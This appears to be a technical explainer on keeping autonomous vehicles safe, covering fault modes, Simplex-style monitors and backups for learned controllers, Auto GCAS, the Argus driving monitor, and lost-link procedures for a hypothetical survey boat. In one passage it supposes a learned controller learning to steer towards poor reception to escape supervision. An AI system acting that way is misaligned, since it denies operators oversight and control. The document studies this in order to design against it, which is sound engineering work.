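Bychkov sets a minimum quality for each function and defines two standards for meeting it. Under the strict standard, quality never falls below the minimum. Under the weaker one, it may fall below the minimum, even to zero, if it recovers within a finite time. The weaker standard is enough for the sonar, but collision avoidance needs the strict one while the boat is under way.

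*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies a similar idea to whole tasks by classifying both successes and failures as safe or unsafe. A boat that aborts its mapping task and gets home is a safe failure. One that finishes its map after drifting through traffic without being hit is an unsafe success, but it would rank higher if only finished maps were counted. A boat that turned for home at every squall would stay safe but never finish a map, so the survey also recommends separating justified interruptions from unnecessary ones.

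### The RobResilience experiments

Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, tested software that decides whether a robot under cyberattack may continue operating. They used a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The designers rate each part as required, important or irrelevant to the current task. The software then checks whether every required part is unaffected by the attack and whether overall performance is still acceptable. If either check fails, the software looks for repairs that would make both pass. If it finds none, the robot halts.

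The software calculates a score instead of measuring performance directly. The score is e^(−(*ac* + *bn*)), where *c* is the number of required parts under attack, *n* is the number of other parts under attack, and *a* and *b* are their weights. In one scenario, an attack stopped both arms while the robot was driving to a target. With *b* set to 0.04, the score was about 0.92, above the threshold of 0.72, and the robot finished. With *b* set to 0.20, the same attack gave a score of 0.67 and the robot halted. When the software could repair one arm, the score rose to about 0.82 and the robot finished.

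The experiments also included a separate limit like those that safety functions need. After an attack on the left wheels, the score was 0.86, above the stricter threshold of 0.80 that applies when a required part is under attack. The robot halted anyway because it needed those wheels and the software had no way to repair them.

The eight scenarios covered the possible combinations of answers, and Imrell and colleagues conclude that the software followed its rules. The scenarios did little to test whether those rules are good. The first two arm scenarios had different outcomes only because the experimenters chose a different value for *b*. The formula also gives an irrelevant part the same weight as an important one, so two idle arms can stop a robot that only needs to drive. Every repair worked, and the software always had correct information about which parts were under attack, which Imrell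 and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Halting is a more reasonable last resort on a flat floor than at sea.

### Switching back and forth

In one RobResilience scenario, the robot went through four rounds of attack and recovery in under 49 seconds. According to the text, the robot finished its task, but the results table lists it as halted. The published rules don't limit the number of recoveries, so a persistent attacker could keep the robot switching between the two states.

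The survey boat could switch back and forth between normal and reduced speed even without an attacker. When its engine passes 95°C, the boat slows down, and the engine may cool below 95°C within minutes. If the boat sped up then, the engine would soon overheat again. Requiring the engine to stay below 80°C for 30 minutes before the boat speeds up prevents these short cycles. Engineers call a gap between the entry and exit thresholds hysteresis. This gap doesn't fix the underlying fault, and the boat could still overheat every hour for the rest of the voyage. The designers might add a counter, so that after the third overheating in 12 hours the boat stays at reduced speed until an operator lifts the restriction.

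Battery voltage tends to recover when the load drops, so a satellite that cuts its load at low voltage and restores it at the same voltage may switch it on and off repeatedly. The recommendations in *Fault Management in Small Satellites* (McDonald and Lightsey), drawn from two small-satellite missions, include low-voltage lock-out, rules for how faults interact, and a simplified diagram of modes.

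Parker's 2013 design had protections of both kinds. The spacecraft could leave solar array safe mode after more than 90 seconds if the temperature was below 125°C, or otherwise 280 seconds after the wings reached their safe angle. A counter also tracked switches between processors. NASA's *Solar Probe Plus Preliminary Design Review* (2014) shows three processors. Faulty readings of excess current in the active processor, for instance, could make the spacecraft switch processors repeatedly. After too many switches, it would enter standby and wait for a command.

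### Too many combinations

Twenty parts that can each work or fail have more than a million combinations, so designers can't write a mode for each one. RobResilience searches every subset of the attacked parts that it can repair. Six such parts have 64 subsets, and each extra part doubles the number. Much of this search looks unnecessary because, under the software's own rules, repairing one more part never makes the result worse. A single check with every available repair applied would therefore show whether recovery is possible. The full search is useful only for finding a smaller set of repairs that also works.

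Grouping faults by effect, as the Parker team did, keeps the number of modes small. But even five modes have 20 possible transitions between them, and two responses can conflict. If the survey boat's engine overheats in the shipping lane, the temperature rule requires the boat to slow down and the lane rule requires it to leave quickly. A general rule to choose the slower mode would keep it in traffic longer. The boat should probably run the engine hot until it is 2 km clear of the lane, if the engine can last the twelve and a half minutes it takes to get there from the middle of the lane. The designers have to set that priority in advance and test the two rules together, because separate tests would not reveal the conflict.

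### When normal operation may resume

A system should not resume its task just because an alarm has stopped. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that it first restore the conditions the task depends on, resolve the problem and obtain renewed authority. The paper also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, since each one can add wear and delay.

Bychkov distinguishes the time a function takes to become acceptable again from the time it takes to return to normal. After the compass fault described earlier, the survey boat's navigation is acceptable as soon as it can steer by satellite positions. It returns to normal only when somebody repairs the connector in port. Until then the boat has one fewer way to check its heading, which an operator should consider before letting it cross the lane.

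Whether a system should resume by itself depends on whether it can tell that the problem has gone and on how much harm waiting would do. According to NASA (2015), Parker can move both up and down between modes without a command. Moving back up by itself makes sense after overheating, because the spacecraft can measure its own temperature and might otherwise wait weeks for an answer from Earth. After repeated processor switches, it may be unable to tell whether the processors or the readings are wrong, so it is safer to let engineers decide.

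The survey boat can likewise return to full speed by itself once its engine has cooled. If its sonar fails and then starts working again, a self-test may not show whether the depth readings are right. The boat could go back over a stretch it mapped before the fault and compare the readings. If they agree, it can resume from the last point with reliable readings. Otherwise, it should keep holding position until an operator answers or its fuel falls to the return reserve.

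## Guarding a controller that cannot be fully trusted

Planned modes help only if the software steering the survey boat does what each mode requires. Suppose the designers want to use a learned controller, trained in simulation, because it handles waves better than any program they could write by hand. They can't test it in every situation, and when it chooses a bad course, fault management has no broken part to find. They could still use it with runtime assurance, which adds a trusted monitor and backup controller.

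### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known form of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup, and adds a monitor and logic for switching between the two.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting routine but not a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. They also give it a time limit, and a verified check tests whether its output is in order. If the fast routine is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

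A vehicle is harder to protect because the monitor often can't check whether a steering command is correct. But it may be able to check whether the backup could still recover after the vehicle carries out the command. Simplex rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest without confirming that they are correct. It therefore depends on switching to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

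Sha also requires that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time. On the survey boat, the learned controller must not be able to overwrite the backup's memory or use up the processor time the backup needs.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle, so improving the secondary controller lets the normal one operate in a wider range of conditions.

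### The boat's switching distance

Suppose the learned controller is steering the survey boat towards a moored barge at 4 m/s, and the backup can slow the boat at 0.2 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 40 metres. A 2-second delay before braking starts adds 8 metres. The radar may also overestimate the distance by 10 metres, so the backup must take over when the radar reads:

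40 + 8 + 10 = 58 metres

If the monitor waited until 50 metres and the radar was reading 10 metres too far, the boat would hit the barge at about 1.8 m/s.

The calculation assumes that the boat doesn't speed up during the delay. If the learned controller could accelerate at 0.2 m/s² for those 2 seconds, the switching distance would rise to about 67 metres. The designers must either cap the boat's speed at 4 m/s by some independent means or allow for the worst that the learned controller could do before the backup takes over.

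The same reasoning gives a limit for any speed *v* and measured distance *d*:

*h*(*d*, *v*) = *d* − 2.5*v*² − 2*v* − 10

The safe set contains every combination for which *h* is zero or more, meaning the backup can still stop in time. *h* reaches zero at 58 metres when the speed is 4 m/s and at 24 metres when it is 2 m/s.

### Control barrier functions

A simple switch does nothing until *h* reaches zero and then brakes hard. A control barrier function instead limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. The usual condition is:

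d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The designers choose the positive constant *α*. If *α* is 0.1 per second, *h* may fall by at most 4 metres a second when it is 40 metres, by 1 metre a second when it is 10 metres, and not at all when it is zero. A boat that starts inside the safe set then stays there, provided the model is accurate and the boat can always carry out a command that meets the condition.

The software checks each command from the learned controller against this condition and, if the command violates it, makes the smallest change needed to satisfy it. At 4 m/s, the boat must stop accelerating 98 metres from the barge. If it were still travelling at that speed 80 metres away, it would have to slow at 0.08 m/s² or more. At 58 metres, the minimum deceleration would be 0.18 m/s², just within the 0.2 m/s² available. The boat therefore slows gradually, and the learned controller keeps some influence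 over its movement.

Not every measure of safety can serve as a barrier function. The designers want the boat to stay at least 10 metres from the barge, but a boat 11 metres away and heading for it at 4 m/s meets that requirement and can't stop in time. The hard part is usually finding a function that accounts for speed, turning and engine limits.

### Reachability analysis and disturbances

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set from a model of the vehicle. It starts with the states that count as a collision and works backwards to every state from which a disturbance could force a collision despite the best possible control. The remaining states are safe. The calculation assumes the wind and current always push in the most harmful direction, up to limits the designers set.

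Reachability analysis takes a lot of computing. If the model has only distance and speed, and the designers divide each into 100 values, the computer must check 10,000 combinations. Modeling two vessels takes six variables, two for their relative position plus a heading and a speed for each vessel, so the computer must check a trillion combinations. Designers therefore simplify the model, do the calculation before departure, or look only a short way ahead while the vehicle is moving. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its engineers use reachability analysis during operation to account for uncertainty about its surroundings, including ocean currents.

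A safety guarantee from either method covers only the disturbances in the model. The 58-metre figure assumes still water. A current of 0.5 m/s towards the barge would carry the boat another 11 metres during the 2-second delay and 20 seconds of braking, so the backup would have to take over at 69 metres. It would also have to hold the boat in position afterwards, because the current would otherwise carry it into the barge. Allowing for a 1 m/s current raises the distance to 80 metres, so the boat can cover less of the seabed around the barge at full speed. The choice of the largest disturbance to allow for therefore depends partly on how useful the boat needs to be.

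### A standard for runtime assurance

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the standards organisation ASTM, sets requirements for designers using this architecture, mainly in uncrewed aircraft. ASTM lists this edition as active. The unverified part may be learned software, a commercial product without aviation safety records, or even a human pilot. The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and backup use it.

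The standard distinguishes the bounds that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the backup takes over. For the survey boat, touching the barge would cross a bound, and the threshold is 58 metres. Between the two, the backup is in control and the runtime assurance is working as intended. If the boat crosses the bound, the runtime assurance has failed, whichever controller made the original mistake.

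Protection exists only where the monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. In set notation, the coverage is:

*D*(protected) = *D*(monitor) ∩ *D*(backup)

If the monitor works in waves of up to 3 metres but the backup can stop the boat only in waves of up to 2 metres, the protection ends at 2 metres. The boat's operating domain extends to 2.5 metres, so its designers would have to improve the backup or shrink the domain.

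ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It recommends, but does not require, that they set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching between controllers. It leaves the required level of reliability to a separate safety assessment.

ASTM claims that this design lets a manufacturer update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This would suit learned software, which developers retrain often. But the designers would still have to check that their margins cover anything the new version could do during the switching delay.

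### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over if the pilot is about to fly into the ground after losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or fixating on a target. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system begins the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at 5 g.

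Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this record makes a failure rate above about 0.18% unlikely at the 95% confidence level.

The latest official figures, from the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, are 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. The head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gave a higher count of 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

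AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. The rescues are strong evidence that it works, but they aren't enough to check the 98% figure, because they don't include any crashes the system failed to prevent.

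Auto GCAS protects only against collisions with the ground. In 2021, AFRL said mid-air collisions accounted for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL had already flight-tested a combined system that also avoids other aircraft, but lacked a suitable data link for sharing aircraft positions. Older aircraft are also hard to equip. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so installing Auto GCAS requires new wiring, structural work and a special flight computer.

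### Argus

Driving in traffic is harder to guard, because the obstacles move and the car can't pull up to avoid them. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor and backup to end-to-end driving systems, in which a single learned model turns camera images into a planned path.

Argus predicts the movements of the car and other road users over the next three seconds. It looks for collisions, missed stop signs and red lights, and cases where the car has stalled. It takes over when four of the last five predictions show a collision or a missed stop sign or red light. The backup controller plans a route around obstacles and sets the car's speed with a formula for following the vehicle ahead. Argus returns control after 20 predictions in a row show no hazard.

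Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three driving systems on 220 short simulated routes and 20 long ones, repeating each experiment five times. The table gives the results without Argus, then with it.

| Driving system | Short routes completed without a violation | Collisions per km on short routes | Driving score on long routes, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 15% → 33% | 8.2 → 4.3 | 0.8 → 1.6 |
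| UniAD | 14% → 40% | 10.7 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.1 |
| VAD | 17% → 39% | 10.7 → 5.2 | 0.4 → 1.6 |

The paper's main result is that Argus improved driving scores by an average of 150%. That figure averages a 54% gain on short routes and a 247% gain on long ones, where the starting scores were close to zero. No system completed any long route, with or without Argus. The short-route results are more informative. They show a large improvement, but the systems were still far too dangerous to use.

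Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came in the three seconds before a violation. By this measure Argus caught 94% of violations, yet collisions on the short routes fell by only about half. Many takeovers probably came too late or gave control to a backup that couldn't avoid the crash, so the condition behind Simplex did not hold. There were still about four collisions per kilometre when Argus received exact positions from the simulator, so better perception would not have solved this.

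Those collisions also limit what we can conclude from the paper's formal guarantee. The guarantee assumes that perception and the model of vehicle motion are accurate. For the backup, it covers only stalling and rear-end collisions with vehicles ahead. The backup's speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary car tyres can achieve.

Timing could also be a problem on a real road, since only a simulator can pause while the software catches up. Argus took about 365 milliseconds to process each camera frame. If it processed one frame at a time, four frames would take nearly 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres.

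### If the monitor uses the same faulty data

A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the controller can fail at the same time, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the survey boat's radar overestimates distances by 30 metres. The backup takes over when the radar reads 58 metres, but the barge is only 28 metres away, and the boat hits it at 2.8 m/s.

Taiwan lost an F-16 in January 2026 after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer that prevented him from seeing his altitude or flight path. The aircraft had no Auto GCAS. But in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the loss on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer fails.

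ASTM addresses this by having the input manager check that readings are within range and consistent with one another and with known behaviour. This would catch a sudden jump in the radar distance. It might miss a constant 30-metre error, because the reading would still fall at the correct 4 metres a second as the boat approached. To catch that error, the boat needs another way to measure the distance, such as a laser rangefinder, and the monitor should act on the shorter reading. ASTM allows several monitors with different methods and inputs for this reason. Independent inputs resolve most of this objection, but they add cost and false alarms.

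### If the backup is wrong for the situation

Stopping protects the survey boat from a moored barge but not from a ship coming towards it. To avoid the head-on ship considered earlier, the boat needs 60 seconds to turn and move aside, and the gap closes by 720 metres in that time. With the same 2-second delay and 10-metre sensing error, the backup must take over when the ship is 754 metres away and turn the boat instead of stopping it.

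The Argus experiments show how much the choice of backup matters. On a ten-route subset with UniAD, a basic backup that only followed the vehicle ahead had 12.3 collisions per kilometre. The full backup, which also responded to other hazards and planned a route around obstacles, had none. (Ten routes were too few to be representative, since the same combination had 4.9 collisions per kilometre on all 220.)

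ASTM lets designers provide several backups and requires a rule for choosing among them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. This works only if at least one of them is safe. In a narrow channel between moored vessels, the boat may have no room to turn and no safe place to stop. The monitor must then keep it from entering the channel, even though nothing is wrong at the entrance. So the designers have to calculate the safe set for the whole route, including places where no backup would be safe.

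### If takeovers are too frequent

Large margins keep the boat safer but interrupt its work more often. Suppose each unnecessary takeover takes 10 minutes while the boat stops, checks its surroundings and returns to its survey line. One takeover an hour would use a sixth of the voyage, while one every 10 hours would use less than 2%. Designers could use estimates like these to set an acceptable false-alarm rate.

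About 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary. On the ten-route subset, Wang and colleagues varied how much evidence it needed before acting, and taking over too readily did almost as much harm as taking over too late. At the chosen setting, four bad predictions out of five, the car completed 60% of routes without a violation. When one bad prediction was enough, Argus missed no violations, but 70% of its takeovers were unnecessary and the car completed only 30% of routes without a violation. When it needed eight bad predictions out of ten, it missed half the violations and the car completed 20% of routes without one.

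Auto GCAS limits unnecessary takeovers by waiting until the last instant, which lets pilots fly low over terrain. Waiting that long requires an accurate prediction and a backup that acts quickly and reliably. Barrier functions can instead make interventions less disruptive by slowing the boat rather than stopping it. With the safe-set function above, the boat could approach within 30 metres of the barge as long as it slowed to about 2.5 m/s.

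The designers can prevent rapid switching with the same remedies as for the overheating engine. The backup might return control only when there are 100 metres of clearance, and keep control after three takeovers in an hour. The designers should also look for the cause of the switching, since ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

### If monitors give conflicting orders

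Designers tend to add a separate monitor for each new hazard, and two monitors can command opposite actions. If a barge is 58 metres ahead and a ship is approaching from the side, one monitor may command the survey boat to stop while another commands it to keep moving out of the ship's path. Aircraft have the same problem, since a fighter that pulls up to avoid a hill could enter the path of another aircraft. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes the combined system mentioned above as the first fully automatic one to prevent both kinds of collision in combat aircraft.

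ASTM requires an arbitrator, a component that uses the monitors' recommendations to select exactly one source of commands at any time. NASA's Resilient Autonomy project developed an aircraft architecture on this principle. Separate monitors cover different hazards, and a component called the Moral Compass determines which monitor may take control based on the harm that could result. On the survey boat, a similar ranking would treat a collision with a crewed ship as worse than damage to the boat itself.

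A ranking is easy to test, but it can be wrong. If the ship alarm is false, obeying it could drive the boat into the barge. A ranking also limits the boat to the actions that the monitors propose, even if a sharp turn would avoid both vessels. Barrier functions can help because they let the software look for a command that satisfies both safety conditions. If no such command exists, the boat should have acted earlier. The designers then have to widen the margins or add the case to the list of failures that the boat will not survive.

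## Responding when the oversight link fails

Runtime assurance works the same way whether or not anyone is watching the survey boat, but decisions reserved for an operator, such as whether to cross the shipping lane, need a working oversight link. A lost-link procedure specifies when the boat treats the link as failed, what it does then, and how an operator regains control.

Gorman and Payne distinguish disturbances, which put a system's performance at risk, from disruptions, the losses of capability that may follow. They argue that disturbances will always occur but that a system can avoid disruptions. The boat's short outages are disturbances, and a good lost-link procedure keeps them from causing disruptions.

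### Heartbeats and timers

A heartbeat is a short message that the shore sends at regular intervals, here once a second, to show that the link is working. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the boat. If the timer runs out, the boat declares the link lost.

The boat must check that each heartbeat is genuine. Otherwise, anyone with a suitable transmitter could keep restarting the timer after the real operator had lost contact. The shore station sends each heartbeat with a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. The boat holds the same key, repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. Each heartbeat also carries a higher number than the one before, so the boat rejects a recording of an old one.

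Even a genuine heartbeat proves only that the shore computer is running. To check on the operator, the designers also need a prompt that a person must answer, perhaps every 15 minutes.

The right timer length depends on how long ordinary outages last. If there are 10 outages an hour and their lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, a timer of *T* seconds runs out 10 × e^(−*T*/20) times an hour.

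| Timer | Declared losses an hour | Declared losses in a 200-hour voyage | Distance travelled before declaring a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3.7 | 736 | 80 m |
| 60 seconds | 0.5 | 100 | 240 m |
| 120 seconds | 0.025 | 5 | 480 m |
| 180 seconds | 0.0012 | 0.25 | 720 m |

Waiting 120 seconds instead of 60 cuts the number of declared losses by a factor of 20, but the boat travels another 240 metres unsupervised whenever the link has really failed. If the boat broke off its survey for 10 minutes after each declared loss, it would lose nearly 17 hours of survey time over the voyage with the 60-second timer and about 50 minutes with the 120-second timer. The boat avoids ships by itself with either timer, so 120 seconds seems the better choice in open water.

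The longer timer helps much less if the outages cluster in bad weather. In the stormy voyage described earlier, 100 of the 2,000 outages average two minutes. The 60-second timer would declare about 93 losses and the 120-second timer about 37, nearly all of them in the 10 hours of storm. Designers should therefore set the timer from a log of individual outage lengths.

Spacecraft engineers make a similar trade-off when they decide how long a reading must stay past its limit before the software acts. Bajwa calls this setting "persistence" and recommends basing it on sensor noise, the time an effect takes to spread and the project's tolerance for risk. The Kepler space telescope entered safe mode several times because of false alarms from sensor noise. Bajwa also describes wait times after a component is switched on. If the boat's radio needs 40 seconds to restart, for example, the boat should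 wait at least that long before treating the restart as a failure.

Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. The timer has to allow for planned silences, such as Parker Solar Probe's 34-day gap, because a shorter fixed timer would send a healthy spacecraft into safe mode. But if the receiver failed just after a command, a spacecraft with a 40-day timer could take 40 days to respond, unless another check caught the failure sooner. The survey boat can respond to a long silence as Parker was designed to, by restarting its radio and trying another antenna, since the fault might well be on board.

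### Silence, delay and interference

While the timer runs, the boat can look for the cause of the silence. A weak signal suggests distance or a damaged antenna. Strong radio noise with no readable messages suggests interference. If the boat loses its satellite position at the same moment, the cause could be jamming or a fault in a power supply that both receivers share. None of these signs is conclusive, so the boat should not wait for a diagnosis before responding.

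Delay is easier to miss because messages still arrive. A satellite relay might store heartbeats and pass them on three minutes late. These late heartbeats would still restart the timer on schedule, but if the boat's position reports were equally late, the operator would see it 720 metres behind its true position. The timer should therefore count from when the shore sent the newest heartbeat, not from when the boat received it.

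### Choosing a response

A vehicle that has lost its link can continue, hold, return, land or terminate. Terminating means deliberately ending the journey, for example by cutting a drone's motors over empty ground.

| Response | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | An approved plan and working collision avoidance | The plan may no longer suit the situation |
| Hold | Energy and a safe place to wait | The vehicle runs out of energy or blocks others |
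| Return | A known position, a clear route and enough energy | The route may cross new hazards |
| Land (or anchor) | A suitable surface, or shallow water, within reach | People or traffic may be there |
| Terminate | A working cut-off | The vehicle may be lost or do damage where it comes down |

Terminating makes sense when a drone is about to leave its permitted area and has no better option. It rarely suits the survey boat, which would drift towards the shipping lane with its engine off. The best response also changes during the voyage, so the designers choose one for each phase.

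| Phase when the boat declares the link lost | First response | If the silence continues |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying in open water | Finish the current survey line | Hold position after 30 minutes |
| Waiting to cross the lane | Hold position on its own side | Keep holding |
| Crossing the lane | Continue until it is 2 km clear | Hold position there |
| Approaching harbour | Go to a waiting area outside the entrance | Anchor there |
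| Anchored with a dead engine | Keep the light, position receiver and radio running | Wait for a recovery vessel |

The fuel limit on holding position still applies.

A false declaration does almost no harm if the response is to finish the survey line. A mild response like this can follow a short timer, but a drastic one needs a longer wait, so the designers should choose the timer and the response together. The response changes at 30 minutes because a silence that long almost certainly has a cause other than an ordinary outage, such as a broken antenna. Even if ordinary outages averaged two minutes, as in the storm, the chance of one lasting 30 minutes would be e^(−15), or about one in three million.

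Crossing the lane takes 500 seconds. With average outages, the boat would declare the link lost during about one crossing in 15 using the 60-second timer, and one in 290 using the 120-second timer. With either timer, it should then keep going, because stopping would leave it in traffic. But it might end up out of contact on the far side without permission to come back. An operator who approves a crossing should therefore also approve the return, or choose a shelter on the far side.

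### Drone and ship rules

Drones face the same choices, often with less time because hovering uses a lot of energy. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule called Part 108 for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, it has been under White House regulatory review since 10 July 2026, and the final rule is due by 7 December. A transport official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* expects it to stay close to what is already public. He said the agency wanted to avoid tying itself to particular technologies, so designers may still have to justify their own timer settings.

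The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships, and that it covers connectivity and remote operations centres, among other subjects. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. The code is goal-based, which generally means that it sets the result a ship must achieve and lets the designer choose how to achieve it.

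Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board. A master on shore could therefore be responsible for a ship that nobody can contact, which is a good reason for the master to approve the lost-link procedure before departure.

### Telling others

Once the boat declares the link lost, it should tell nearby vessels and the coastal traffic service that nobody is supervising it and what it will do next. The message has to be accurate. A boat that has lost only its link can still steer, so it would mislead other vessels by using the standard "not under command" signal. That signal means that a vessel can't manoeuvre as the collision rules require, and most other vessels must keep clear of it. The signal would be correct if the engine had also failed.

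In the United States, an uncrewed aircraft can broadcast transponder code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers to a lost link. Other pilots may also need to know that the link is lost. AVweb reports that the proposed Part 108 would, in some circumstances, require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Pilots can't give way to a drone they haven't noticed, and once the link is lost, the drone's operator can't steer it out of their path. The US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

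### Authority should not widen

Losing supervision should not give a system permission to do anything it could not do under supervision. The survey boat may avoid ships and restart its engine during an outage because it was already allowed to do both. If losing the link allowed it to cross the lane, anyone able to block the link could send it into traffic. Training could also reward a learned controller for steering towards places with poor reception, if the boat could complete more of its task there.

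Emergencies are harder to design for. If a boat's only shelter from a storm is across a shipping lane, staying put could be more dangerous than crossing. The designers could allow the boat to cross when the waves exceed 2.5 metres and it has no other shelter, whether or not the link is working, and let an operator forbid it. Jamming the link would then prevent the operator from forbidding the crossing, but it would not allow the boat to cross in calm weather.

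The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

The 2023 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, doesn't contain that clause. Its closest requirement is that weapons complete engagements within limits of time, place and other conditions that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". If the link is down, it can't obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement. A weapon that can stay within its limits may continue without a link, because losing the link doesn't by itself trigger the requirement.

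The directive's definitions preserve some of the old protection. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If designers let it choose its own targets after losing contact, it becomes an autonomous weapon, which senior officials must normally approve before development and again before fielding. Certain defensive weapons are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The protection therefore depends on how officials classify the weapon, whereas the 2012 clause was a direct design requirement.

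Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2023 directive still recognises degraded communications, jamming and spoofing as possible causes of failure. It also specifies that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

This policy is under revision. President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That period ended in early September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording or may soon do so.

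NDTV also reports that targeting guidance approved in April envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Losing the link to such a system would end the monitoring, so an explicit rule for lost communications is more important. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bars companies from disabling already deployed models, so designers can't count on a supplier to send a stop command as a backup.

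### Handing control back

When the survey boat's heartbeats resume, the operator may know less about the boat's situation than the boat's own computer does. The boat could return control in four steps:

1. It waits until the link has worked for 60 seconds without a break.
2. It reports its position, mode and faults, what it did during the outage, and what it plans to do next.
3. The operator reads the report and confirms it.
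4. The boat transfers control when it is not in the middle of a manoeuvre, such as avoiding a ship.

The 60-second wait has to be short because the link drops so often. In an average hour, the boat has 3,400 seconds of contact and 10 outages, so the link works for 340 seconds at a time on average. An outage would interrupt about one 60-second wait in six, but about five in six if the designers required 10 minutes of unbroken contact.

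Bajwa recommends practising fault management with operators to learn how much information they need and how quickly they need it. This matters because an operator who receives 50 pages of logs may confirm them without reading them.

#### Stale and replayed commands

A restored link may deliver commands that the operator sent during the outage. A stale command is genuine but too old to be safe. An order to turn north that was sensible 10 minutes ago might now send the boat towards a barge. A replayed command has been recorded by somebody and sent again. Its authentication code is still valid, so a system that checks only the code would accept it.

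Numbering the commands stops simple replays, because the boat rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. But an attacker could block a command and deliver it later, when its number would still be new. An expiry time prevents this. For example, an ordinary stop command might expire 30 seconds after the operator sends it.

Expiry times need a reliable clock. A clock that gains or loses 10 seconds in every million would be off by about 7 seconds after a 200-hour voyage, which is accurate enough for a 30-second limit. The boat should not reset this clock from unchecked satellite signals, because a false signal could turn it back and make an expired command appear valid.

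Another method needs no clock. The boat sends a random number, and the operator must include it in the command. This adds a full round trip, which is short for the boat but would take about 6 to 44 minutes for a spacecraft at Mars.

Permission to cross the lane should expire because the traffic changes, but a prohibition, such as an order to stay out of an area, should remain in force until an operator withdraws it.

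#### When two operators reconnect

If one shore centre loses contact with the boat, a second may try to take over. When the link returns, both may send commands with valid keys, and the boat could turn back and forth as it follows one centre and then the other.

The boat can prevent conflicting commands from two operators by granting control to one at a time. Each grant has a new number, and the boat rejects any command that carries an old one. The grant expires after five minutes unless the operator renews it. The other operator can still watch and send an emergency stop. The boat should issue the grants itself, because two control centres that can't reach each other might each conclude that they are in charge. If the operator in control drops out, the other may have to wait up to five minutes to take over.

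### Designing for hostile interference

An attacker who knows the lost-link procedure can trigger it. Suppose the boat declared a loss after 120 seconds without contact, then held position for 10 minutes. Someone who jammed the link for two minutes in every twelve could cut the boat's survey time to a sixth. A fixed route home would be worse, because the attacker would also know where the boat was going.

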